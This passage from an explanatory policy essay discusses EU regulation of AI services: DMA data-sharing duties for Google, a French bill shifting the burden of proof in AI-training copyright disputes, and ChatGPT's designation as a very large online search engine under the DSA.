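The other part of the proceedings would require Google to share with competing search engines, on fair terms, anonymised records of what people search for and click on. The Commission wants chatbot companies that offer search to qualify for this data. It therefore already treats a chatbot with a search function as a search engine under the DMA, at least when doing so benefits the chatbot's owner.

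### The French copyright bill

Colangelo has also written about the burden of proof in disputes over AI training. A writer who sues an AI company must normally show that the company used the writer's work. Under a bill in the French Senate, a plausible indication of use would create a presumption that the company used the work, and the company would then have to prove that it didn't.

In Truth on the Market's *C'est Presumé*, he accepts that the bill addresses a real problem, because only the developer knows what went into its model. He thinks a careful shift in the burden of proof could help both sides, but he objects that the bill treats different kinds of evidence alike. A server log showing that a company's software copied a newspaper's archive is strong evidence, while a chatbot's answer in that newspaper's style is much weaker, since the model might have picked up the style elsewhere.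 Either might be enough to shift the burden under a single test of plausibility.

Rights holders have a good answer to part of this. If courts insisted on strong evidence such as server logs, authors would still struggle to prove that their work was used, because the companies hold the logs. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but authors can rarely tell from a summary whether the data included a particular book. A developer with good records could rebut a weak claim at fairly low legal cost.

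Developers can still find it hard to prove that a work was absent from their training data, especially if they are small companies that trained on someone else's dataset or if other websites have quoted the text at length. A graduated rule would meet much of Colangelo's objection. Strong evidence could shift the whole burden of proof to the developer, while weaker evidence could require it only to disclose its records.

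### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on illegal content and other online harms. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put the number of people using its search function at 159.1 million. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT is the first generative AI service to receive such a designation, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. OpenAI will have to assess the risks ChatGPT poses to society, reduce them, and pay for independent audits.

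In "One AI, Two Rulebooks", Colangelo notes that ChatGPT also drafts memos and plans trips, and argues that the label sounds technical but "captures a central problem". The two rulebooks are presumably the DSA and the AI Act, which already regulates the models behind ChatGPT.

It is hard in practice to tell where search ends. Stan (2026) explains in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the conversational part. A user may move between the two within one conversation without noticing. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), by two researchers at The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, had proposed treating ChatGPT as a hybrid because it also hosts custom applications. But platforms are generally not liable for unlawful material from their users until they know about it, and Stan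 argues that a platform label would have given OpenAI this protection.

The designation also weakens the claim that the DMA doesn't clearly reach independent AI services. The two laws define a search engine in almost the same words, so the Commission would find it awkward to treat ChatGPT's search function as a search engine under one but not the other. OpenAI would not become a gatekeeper automatically, because the DMA's presumption requires three years above the user thresholds and ChatGPT has offered search to the public only since late 2024. But the Commission can also designate a company it expects to gain an entrenched position in the near future, as ICLE acknowledges. The duties would then probably apply only to ChatGPT's search function, unless the Commission also classed ChatGPT as a virtual assistant.
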